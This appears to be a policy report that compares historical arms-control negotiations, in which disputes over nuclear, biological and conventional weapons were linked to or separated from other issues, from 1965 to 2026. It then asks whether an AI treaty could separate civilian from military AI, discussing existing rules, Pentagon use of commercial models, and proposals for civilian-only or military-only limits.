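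Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, while five states that had already tested them may keep theirs for the time being. Governments without nuclear weapons therefore most wanted to link this ban to obligations for the nuclear powers. India, Sweden and others argued that they should not give up the option of building a bomb without such obligations. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for an "acceptable balance" between the duties of the two groups.

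The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to settle proliferation first. Their identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, submitted in August 1967, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries pressed for an article on disarmament, and the final treaty included one. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Article VI obliges every party to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and names no particular weapon or measure.

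The NPT limited something that mattered less to the nuclear powers' own strength, because they kept their arsenals. They could also ask others to accept inspections that they had refused themselves. International inspectors check civilian nuclear plants in the non-nuclear states, and Goldschmidt points out that this closely resembles the Soviet proposals of 1947. The statement rejecting those proposals, which he had helped draft, called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that nobody could make them. By February 1986, 127 non-nuclear states had joined the NPT.

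Giving up the option to build a bomb could matter a great deal to non-nuclear states, and the promise in Article VI helped make the bargain acceptable. It did not persuade India, which stayed out and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. States that joined could press the nuclear powers at review conferences every five years, but slow disarmament did not entitle them to suspend the treaty's main obligations. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, with a new set of disarmament commitments, but they could no longer let it expire if the nuclear powers failed to honour those commitments.

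A treaty that let the United States and China keep developing frontier AI while other countries agreed not to would probably meet the same objection. The other countries might ask for a timetable instead of another general promise.

### Biological weapons, 1968–72

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. In August 1968 Britain proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. It argued that governments were more likely to give up weapons that armies had hardly used than chemical weapons, which several armies considered essential and which would need more elaborate verification.

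The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They feared that banning only biological weapons would weaken the older rule against using either, or suggest that chemical weapons were acceptable. The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam made this a practical concern. In September 1969 the Soviet side submitted its own draft convention covering both kinds of weapon.

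Two months later, on 25 November, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, but the United States kept its chemical stockpile. American officials doubted the military value of biological weapons, since their effects were slow and hard to predict and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

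Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges the parties to continue negotiating in good faith towards early agreement on a ban on chemical weapons. This promise to the countries that had wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon helped to answer the fear that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons respectable. The low military value of biological weapons probably did more to make the convention possible.

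Ease of verification cannot explain the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Hancock had complained in 1946 that nobody knew how to control these weapons. That was still true in 1972, and the negotiators did without inspectors. A party that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had vetoes. The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The convention still has no standing verification system. Daley attributes this partly to the difficulty of telling weapons work from legitimate biotechnology, and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

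In Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, states promised to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. They reached one 21 years later, while the NPT's promise of nuclear disarmament remains unfulfilled. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans production and stockpiles and provides for an international inspectorate. Article IX probably explains little of this success, since Article VI of the NPT also called for negotiations in good faith. By 1993 the Cold War had ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks of chemical weapons, had already agreed in June 1990 to destroy most of them.

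## What happened when nuclear talks were tied to other disputes?

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over the long-range missiles and bombers at the centre of their military power, which earlier agreements had not limited. Both governments, and later Russia's, at times made those talks depend on another weapon, a war or the other side's troops abroad. Demands about a closely related weapon sometimes produced a deal, but demands about conduct elsewhere mostly delayed or ended agreements and did little to change that conduct.

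### Nixon and Kissinger, 1969

President Lyndon Johnson tried to keep arms talks separate from other disputes. In July 1968 he announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on strategic weapons, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia the next month and the planned talks did not take place.

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 with a different policy. *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, a State Department collection of documents, reproduces his letter of 4 February telling the secretaries of state and defense that "the great issues are fundamentally interrelated". Nixon was willing to keep cultural and scientific exchanges separate from political disputes, but not talks on strategic weapons. He feared that Moscow would use the weapons talks as a "safety valve" while it caused trouble elsewhere. He wanted to link their timing partly to progress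 in the Middle East and in the Paris talks on Vietnam, and he kept open the possibility of holding no talks at all.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He said people in the 1950s had argued that governments must settle their political disputes before they could limit arms. A later school treated the arms race as largely independent of politics. Ten years of negotiating on that basis had produced some agreements, he said, but both armaments and tension had grown. Kissinger could think of many dangerous incidents since the late 1940s that arose from political relationships, but hardly any from the balance of arms.

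Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran ambassador to Moscow, disagreed. He told Nixon and Kissinger on 7 February that demanding political concessions before the talks could backfire. He also thought the Soviet Union would be less likely to stir up trouble over Berlin once it had a date for missile talks. On 13 February the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State William Rogers that his government was ready to start and that it would be unfortunate to link the talks to progress on other issues.

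Nixon gave Dobrynin a softer version of the policy when they met on 17 February. He said that agreement on one issue did not have to wait until others were settled, but that progress in one area was bound to affect the rest. For example, if trouble broke out over Berlin, senators would be less willing to approve the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though Nixon himself wanted it. Dobrynin accepted the general point but thought it wiser not to begin with the hardest problems.

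The next day Kissinger described two schools of thought to Nixon. One held that rivals share some interests, above all survival, and should keep talks on those interests separate from their other conflicts. Arms talks could then be a "firebreak" that stopped a confrontation from spreading to the whole relationship. The other held that Moscow would offer progress on arms to weaken American resistance elsewhere, and that a firebreak might encourage Moscow to take more risks because it would have less to lose. Kissinger leaned towards the second. The same disagreement would arise if Washington and Beijing negotiated over AI during a crisis over Taiwan.

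The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, with no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. Nixon's policy of tying the talks to other disputes could work only if the Soviet Union wanted the talks enough to make concessions elsewhere. But the United States wanted them too, because the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. Two weeks before a summit in Moscow in May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could have retaliated by cancelling the summit, but he received Nixon anyway.

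### Missiles and missile defences, 1970–72

Nixon had more success linking limits on missiles to limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. If one country builds ABM systems, its rival may build more missiles to get past them, so a limit on defences affects how useful a limit on missiles is.

The Soviet Union wanted to limit only missile defences. *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study by Garrity and Mahan based on Nixon's secret White House recordings, reports that Moscow formally proposed in December 1970 to conclude an ABM agreement first and leave offensive missiles until later. That would have let it continue its missile programme. The United States had more or less stopped adding missiles, though it was preparing to put several warheads on each. It also planned a larger ABM system than the Soviet one around Moscow, and Nixon saw the planned system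 as his main leverage. If he traded it for Soviet limits on defences alone, he would have little left to offer for limits on Soviet missiles.

Some American officials and outside experts nevertheless preferred to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems first. They argued that once both sides had firm limits on ABM systems, neither would feel pressure to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

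Washington wanted one comprehensive agreement, while Moscow wanted an agreement on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences alone. Kissinger took the dispute to a private channel with Dobrynin, without telling the secretaries of state or defense. On 9 January 1971 he offered to accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union would begin building no new intercontinental missile launchers while the two sides worked on offensive limits. On 20 May, Nixon (1971) read a joint statement on television announcing that the governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with concluding" it, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Both governments had given up their original positions.

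The two governments soon disagreed about what they had promised. Kissinger had asked for the word "simultaneously" in a letter from the Soviet premier, but settled for Dobrynin's assurance that the letter already implied it. Within days, Soviet negotiators in Vienna said they would discuss the offensive freeze only after the ABM agreement had been fully negotiated, although both could be concluded together. Kissinger considered this a ploy to separate the two. He told the American ambassador at the four-power talks on Berlin to drag them out, because he believed Moscow was anxious for a Berlin agreement. Garrity and Mahan note that he was prepared to do this even if it risked bringing down the allied West German government.

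On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed an ABM Treaty of unlimited duration and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Article VIII of the Interim Agreement required both to take effect at the same time, so they were clearly linked as a package. The linkage worked at least partly because each side had something the other wanted to stop. But the freeze left Moscow with more launchers than the United States, so the terms were not especially hard on it.

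The United States also tried to make the survival of the ABM Treaty depend on further limits on offensive weapons. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, declared that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could be a basis for withdrawing. Five years passed without such limits, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years.

The Nixon administration was less insistent about two smaller agreements, one to improve the hotline and the other to prevent accidental nuclear war. The Americans had wanted to hold both back for the final package, while the Soviets wanted to sign them separately. On 28 May 1971 Kissinger told Nixon that he had proposed signing the hotline agreement early. The two governments signed both agreements that September, eight months before the missile agreements. Better warning of an accident helped both countries whatever happened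 in the missile talks. The United States and China would benefit in the same way from their 2026 channel for AI incidents.

### SALT II and Afghanistan, 1979–80

In 1978, during the SALT II talks, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to slow the negotiations in response to Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep the talks separate from that dispute. Carter did not make the treaty conditional on Soviet conduct in Africa, but he warned that such conduct would make it harder to ratify. He and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, which set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, on 18 June 1979.

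Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II. The White House (1980) explained that he still thought ratification served American security, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time". Carter said in *Address by President Carter to the Nation* that his government would also delay new consulates and most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under consideration. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

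The treaty may have been failing before the invasion. The State Department's history of the talks describes a letter in which 19 senators set out serious concerns, and 34 votes could have defeated it. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and then campaigned against the treaty, recalled that it had only about 55 supporters. In *Edward L. Rowny*, he described it as "dead in the water for several months" by December. As an opponent, he had reason to remember it that way, but a January 1980 press report in the CIA Reading Room shows that people close to the debate already disagreed about whether the treaty had been nearly dead before the invasion.

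Both governments broadly observed the SALT II limits without ratification until the United States exceeded them in November 1986. They could count each other's launchers by satellite, so blocking ratification did less damage to SALT II than it might do to a cap on AI training, which satellites can't check.

### Space weapons and the INF Treaty, 1983–87

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, some of them based in space. That November new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). INF missiles could reach Moscow from West Germany, or London from the western Soviet Union, but couldn't cross the Atlantic. According to the State Department, the Reagan administration spent 1984 looking for a way to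 restart arms talks, and SDI was a major point of contention.

In January 1985, Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko met in Geneva and agreed to negotiate in three groups, one each on space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range missiles. According to an American record at the Reagan Library, Gromyko wanted no agreement in one group to become final until all three had reached agreement, with some exceptions. Shultz accepted that the subjects were related but wanted to seek agreement in each group on its own merits.

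Their joint statement of 8 January, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, committed them to having all the questions "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The Los Angeles Times (1985) noted that this closely followed Gromyko's words on arriving in Geneva. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former official in the Nixon and Ford administrations, told the newspaper that the statement contained "mushy compromise language". The statement allowed the talks to begin in March without settling whether one agreement could go ahead without the others.

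The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, changed his mind more than once about whether an agreement on intermediate-range missiles had to be tied to space and strategic weapons. In Paris in October 1985, he said the two sides could reach one without a direct link. But when he met Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, he again presented all three subjects as a package.

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal in Iceland. They agreed in outline to halve their strategic weapons and to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. They also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without any agreement, even on intermediate-range missiles, where little still divided them.

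On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would separate those missiles from the package and sign an agreement on them without delay. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, had recommended this in a memorandum three days earlier. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, had also argued at a Moscow forum that month for untying the package. Sakharov thought a space shield would never work well enough against a large arsenal to justify holding up reductions.

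Intermediate-range missiles were the easiest issue to separate from SDI. The American Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, so Moscow would gain from its removal whatever happened to SDI. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each country to inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

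Talks on strategic weapons were still tied to the dispute over SDI. In the week of the signing, The Harvard Crimson (1987) reported that Shultz was less hopeful than Reagan about a treaty on these weapons. Shultz said the Soviets had linked such a treaty to SDI before, "and I don't sense any particular delinkage".

The INF Treaty is probably the best evidence that separating issues can help. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on a package that included limits on SDI, Reagan's plan for space defences, but signed the INF Treaty on its own 14 months later. By then, however, Gorbachev also had less need to limit SDI by treaty, because Democrats had won control of the Senate in November 1986 and Congress was resisting the plan.

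### START and the ABM Treaty, 1989–2010

In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped requiring an agreement on space weapons before it would conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), but it kept a weaker link between the two issues. On 13 June 1991, seven weeks before the signing, it declared that START would be effective and viable only if both countries complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It added that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for leaving START. The United States replied that exercising its legal rights under the ABM Treaty would give Moscow no such grounds.

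Russia inherited START when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, the event Moscow had warned about, but Russia remained in START until it expired in December 2009. Leaving START would have freed the United States from the treaty's limits and ended Russian inspections of American missiles.

A second treaty, START II, fared worse and never took effect. The American and Russian presidents signed it in January 1993 to ban multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Russia's parliament approved it in April 2000, but only on the condition that the United States also approve several agreements related to the ABM Treaty. The US Senate never approved them. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

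The outcomes differed partly because Russia could ignore its own warning about START, whereas the condition on START II legally kept that treaty from ever taking effect. Russia's interests in the two treaties also differed. START II would have required Russia to scrap its heaviest missiles, and many Russian politicians were glad to be rid of the treaty.

Russia issued another warning in April 2010, when it signed New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It declared that the treaty could be viable only if the United States refrained from building up its missile defences. The United States went on improving them, and Russia did not withdraw.

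### Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, 1999–2023

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, capped each alliance's tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following year, and some of its members later joined NATO. Thirty countries signed an adapted treaty with a separate limit for each country in Istanbul in November 1999.

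At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002, to close two bases in Georgia by July 2001 and to negotiate over two others. NATO governments then refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept these promises. Russia ratified it in 2004 and argued that the promises were political matters with no legal bearing on the treaty. The NATO countries could reasonably answer that the adapted treaty allowed a country to station forces abroad only with the host's consent, which neither Georgia nor Moldova had given.

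This attempt at linkage by conduct partly succeeded. Russia removed much of its heavy equipment, and by November 2007 it had left the last two bases it acknowledged having in Georgia. Georgia disputed whether Russia had closed another base, at Gudauta. Russian troops stayed in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova.

This linkage did serious damage. Russia complained that the original 1990 treaty still divided Europe into two blocs, one of which no longer existed, and that the Baltic states had joined NATO without any treaty limits on their forces. It suspended its participation in December 2007, which ended inspections on its territory. The adapted treaty never took effect. In August 2008 Russia fought a war with Georgia, and it then stationed more troops in two breakaway Georgian regions. It formally withdrew from the original treaty in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended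 their own participation.

By waiting for full compliance before ratifying, NATO governments lost their best means of inspecting Russian conventional forces years before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ratification might not have kept Russia in the treaty, especially after the invasion.

### New START and its end, 2020–26

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021 unless the United States and Russia agreed to extend it. In 2020, the Trump administration first wanted a new agreement that included China. It later offered a one-year extension in return for a freeze on all nuclear warheads. Russia eventually accepted a freeze in principle, but not the checks the United States wanted.

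Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021 and proposed extending New START for five years without conditions. Russia agreed, and the extension took effect on 3 February. In the same weeks, Biden confronted President Vladimir Putin about the hacking of American government agencies and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but he did not make the extension depend on either. The treaty allowed an extension without another vote in the US Senate, so senators could not hold up the extension over Russian conduct, as they could have with a new treaty.

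The separation lasted about two years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in February 2023, a year into its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports Putin's explanation that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat. He also had a direct military reason, because Ukrainian drones had struck a base for Russia's nuclear-capable bombers two months earlier. Russia promised to keep observing the treaty's numerical limits.

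On 2 June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered to discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START with Russia without waiting to resolve other disputes. He made a similar offer to China. In January 2024 Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov publicly rejected the idea of separating strategic arms from the war in Ukraine. He saw no basis for talks while the West was waging what he called a hybrid war against Russia, and he suspected that Washington mainly wanted to resume inspections.

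Chinese and American officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their countries' first discussion of nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations on another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The sales continued. But China gave up little by suspending the consultations, since it had shown no interest in limiting its arsenal and had not taken up American proposals for reducing nuclear risks. It still engaged with the United States on a related subject four months later, when Xi and Biden reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

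By 2025, Washington and Moscow had swapped positions on linkage. Although the war in Ukraine continued, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump did not commit to this and wanted China to join a new agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the day before the treaty expired, called "true arms control" impossible without China. A government's attitude to linkage evidently depends on what it stands to gain at the time, as it did in 1946 and 1951.

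New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked. But *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reported that a White House spokeswoman knew of no agreement to keep to the old terms. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries did agree to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which they had suspended in 2021.

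Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* reports that the United States now wants a future treaty to cover China and Russia's shorter-range tactical nuclear weapons, while Russia wants it to include Britain and France. The article puts the American and Russian arsenals at roughly 4,000 warheads each. Tandon cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China has at least 600. China says its forces are on a different scale and refuses to join disarmament talks "at this stage". Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* adds that China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits.

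These demands could delay even a simple US–Russian agreement. In late September, Putin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement for New START should already have begun because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date and announced no arms control negotiations. Their declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American, Russian or Chinese nuclear forces, and the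 promised dialogue has not led to negotiations.

### The cases compared

The table brings together the cases from 1921 to 2026.

| Case | Linkage | Who wanted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1921–22 | Scope: ships and Pacific bases | Japan | Treaty; limits lasted until the end of 1936 |
| Atomic energy, 1946–52 | Scope: atomic and other weapons | Soviet Union in 1946; United States from 1950 | No agreement |
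| Nuclear tests, 1957–63 | Scope: tests and wider disarmament | Western powers in 1957; Soviet Union in 1961 | Both dropped it; partial ban in 1963 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1965–68 | Scope: non-proliferation and disarmament | Non-nuclear states | Treaty with a promise of disarmament talks |
| Biological weapons, 1968–72 | Scope: biological and chemical weapons | Soviet Union, allies and non-aligned states | Soviet Union dropped it; separate ban in 1972, chemical ban in 1993 |
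| Opening of SALT, 1969 | Conduct: Vietnam and the Middle East | United States | Talks began without a settlement of either |
| Missiles and defences, 1970–72 | Package | United States | Two agreements, which took effect together |
| Hotline and accidents, 1971 | Package: with the missile agreements | United States | It relented; separate agreements |
| SALT II, 1980 | Conduct: Afghanistan | United States | Never ratified; limits broadly observed until 1986 |
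| Space and nuclear arms, 1985–87 | Package | Soviet Union | Failed at Reykjavik; INF Treaty after separation |
| START, 1991 | Package: a warning about the ABM Treaty | Soviet Union | START outlasted the ABM Treaty |
| START II, 2000–02 | Package: a binding condition about the ABM Treaty | Russia | Never took effect |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1999–2023 | Conduct: troops in Georgia and Moldova | NATO countries | Partial withdrawal; adapted treaty never took effect |
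| New START extension, 2021 | None | Nobody, after Washington dropped earlier conditions | Five-year extension |
| New START and a successor, 2023–24 | Conduct: Ukraine | Russia | No inspections or new talks; Russia promised to keep to the limits |
| US–China nuclear talks, 2024 | Conduct: arms sales to Taiwan | China | Talks suspended; sales continued |
| Successor to New START, 2025–26 | Scope: tactical weapons, as well as more countries | United States; Russia on Britain and France | No negotiations announced |

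None of the five attempts at linkage by conduct achieved everything its sponsor wanted, but this doesn't show that linkage caused the failures. Seventeen cases is a very small sample, and the cases aren't independent, since Washington and Moscow took part in all but two and often acted on what had happened the time before.

States also tend to link issues when relations are already bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments hold ten negotiations when relations are good and ten when they are bad. Each negotiation has an 80% chance of success in good times and a 20% chance in bad times, whether or not it is linked to other issues. If governments link two of the good-time negotiations and eight of the bad-time ones, they can expect 3.2 successes in the ten linked negotiations and 6.8 in the ten separate ones. Linkage would appear to cut the success rate by more than half, even though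 it had no effect.

Some governments may also have demanded linkage because they didn't want an agreement, as Stalin perhaps did in 1946, so their talks would probably have failed anyway. States often chose to separate the agreements that required the fewest concessions, such as the hotline, which makes separation look more effective than it is. Historians may also miss unspoken threats that worked, because a government that gives in has little reason to admit it.

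Negotiations in which one side dropped a demand partway through are more informative, since many other circumstances stayed the same. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature about a year after the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty. The INF Treaty followed nine months after Gorbachev's announcement, and the New START extension came two weeks after Biden's inauguration. Even these cases leave some doubt about cause. A government may drop a demand because it has decided it wants the agreement, and that decision could explain the agreement just as well as the separation does.

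## Can a treaty draw a line between civilian and military AI?

Governments that agree to negotiate over AI alone still have to decide which AI the agreement would cover. They could limit only civilian AI, only military AI, all large training runs regardless of who carries them out, or a few dangerous uses. The choice largely determines how far an agreement would reach into the armed forces, and so whether diplomats could keep it separate from other arms talks. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate because general-purpose models mostly don't fall into two distinct types, the way merchant ships and battleships do.

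### How existing rules divide the field

Most AI rules so far leave the armed forces out. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample. Military AI often falls under unpublished instruments instead, so outsiders can't tell whether a country has secret rules or no rules at all.

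Diplomats at the United Nations have split military and civilian AI between two processes. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (Resolution 79/239, 2024) covers the whole life of military AI, from design and testing to sale and use, and excludes civilian AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (Resolution 79/325, 2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. On the military side, a separate group of government experts already discusses lethal autonomous weapons.

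A model with both civilian and military users fits badly into this scheme. Suppose a company trains a model for general sale, and a year later an army adopts it to help choose targets. The UN's scientific panel could study the model as a product but not its use in targeting. The resolution on military AI covers targeting and, on paper, design and development, but the company wasn't designing a military system when it trained the model. Neither resolution is binding, so for now the gap affects only what governments study and discuss, but it would be a loophole in a treaty that set limits.

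The word "exclusively" gives the EU a partial answer. Under the preamble to the AI Act, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the rules. Its developer has to comply even if an army is among the customers, though the army's own use is exempt. A system developed by a defence ministry only for its own forces would be entirely exempt. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that civil rules will still affect the armed forces indirectly. For example, an army that buys a commercial model gets whatever safety testing the civilian market required.

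### Armed forces and commercial models

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that started with a version of Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT. Much of this use is probably office work, but some is closer to combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

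Civilian AI can also reach armed forces through defence contractors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that contractors already make command software that assigns tasks to drones, and that several have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. They think frontier models will probably augment these tools. China's armed forces seem to be doing something similar. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese military had requested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, in tenders.

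In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who decides what a commercial model may do for the armed forces. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Yet Axios reported that by April the National Security Agency was using the company's newest model.

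Anthropic's restrictions were terms of use for a model that it also sold to banks and drug companies, so they separated acceptable from unacceptable uses of a single product. The Pentagon would not accept two such restrictions from an American supplier. It would presumably be even less willing to accept a longer list from China, although a treaty would also restrict China's forces.

### Limits on civilian AI only

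One response is to leave out armies and start with companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether their regulators enforce agreed minimum standards. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make enforcing these trade bans a condition of certification, so countries would have to enforce them to keep their own market access.

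Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight but cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration, though, can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short from flying to the United States. For AI, this design would use trade as leverage, which is in practice a form of linkage, but it would not require an agreement on weapons.

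Trager and colleagues give three reasons for putting civilian AI first. First, private companies were doing most of the leading work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against roughly $3 billion from the US government. Second, all the leading AI countries were discussing domestic regulation, so adding international rules looked feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want it to delay everything else. They favour work on military AI in parallel and expect civilian rules to help, because inspectors could practise their methods on companies first and much military technology depends on civilian suppliers.

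Civilian AI is hard to define. In their footnotes, Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what is built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere they base the distinction on the context in which the technology is used. These two tests give different results in the most important case, the military use of a commercial model. Claude is civilian by the first test because a company built it for general sale, but it becomes military by the second when a commander uses it to plan a raid.

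A test based on who builds a model is easier to apply than one based on its use, because a regulator can see who is training a model long before anyone knows what it will be used for. But a state could escape the limits by moving a training run from a company to a defence laboratory, perhaps with the same engineers and chips. A test based on use would prevent this, but the rules would then depend on what happens after training, when a cap on training can no longer help.

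In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect these to need a different approach. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves a serious part of the danger for later. Trager and colleagues point out that military competition can be much fiercer than competition between firms, and that states behind in a race may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. Trade bans would also put little direct pressure on a military programme, since armies don't normally depend on income from exporting their targeting software.

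A civilian-only agreement would be the easiest of the four to negotiate separately from other arms, at least while companies lead frontier development. It would become less useful if governments took over that development, and the agreement would give them a reason to do so.

### Limits on military AI only

The opposite approach would restrict armies and leave companies alone. States have done this with other general-purpose technologies. Lamberth and Scharre observe that between 1868 and 1936 European powers limited exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft without trying to control chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Several of those limits failed because of how the weapons turned out to work in war, not because diplomats couldn't define them. For example, the rules required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left the submarine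 vulnerable even if the ship was only lightly armed.

Lamberth and Scharre nonetheless consider a total ban unworkable. They compare it to an agreement among nineteenth-century states to have "no industrialization". A ban on all military AI would cover payroll and weather forecasting as well as weapons, and the parties would argue over which software counted as AI. They see more promise in limits on particular applications.

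Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, suggest a middle option of limiting computing power only for military systems. Applying such limits to all AI is controversial because it could concentrate power and harm innovation, privacy and economic competition. Limiting only military systems might avoid most of these harms while still giving inspectors something to measure.

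Their proposal depends on a hypothesis they have not yet tested, that computing power tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. They call for experiments on how computing resources affect autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the relationship held, states could build a system to monitor military computing, much as they have for nuclear activities. If it didn't, the limits would apply to the wrong thing. For example, a small, fast model that controls a drone swarm could be more dangerous than a large one that summarises reports.

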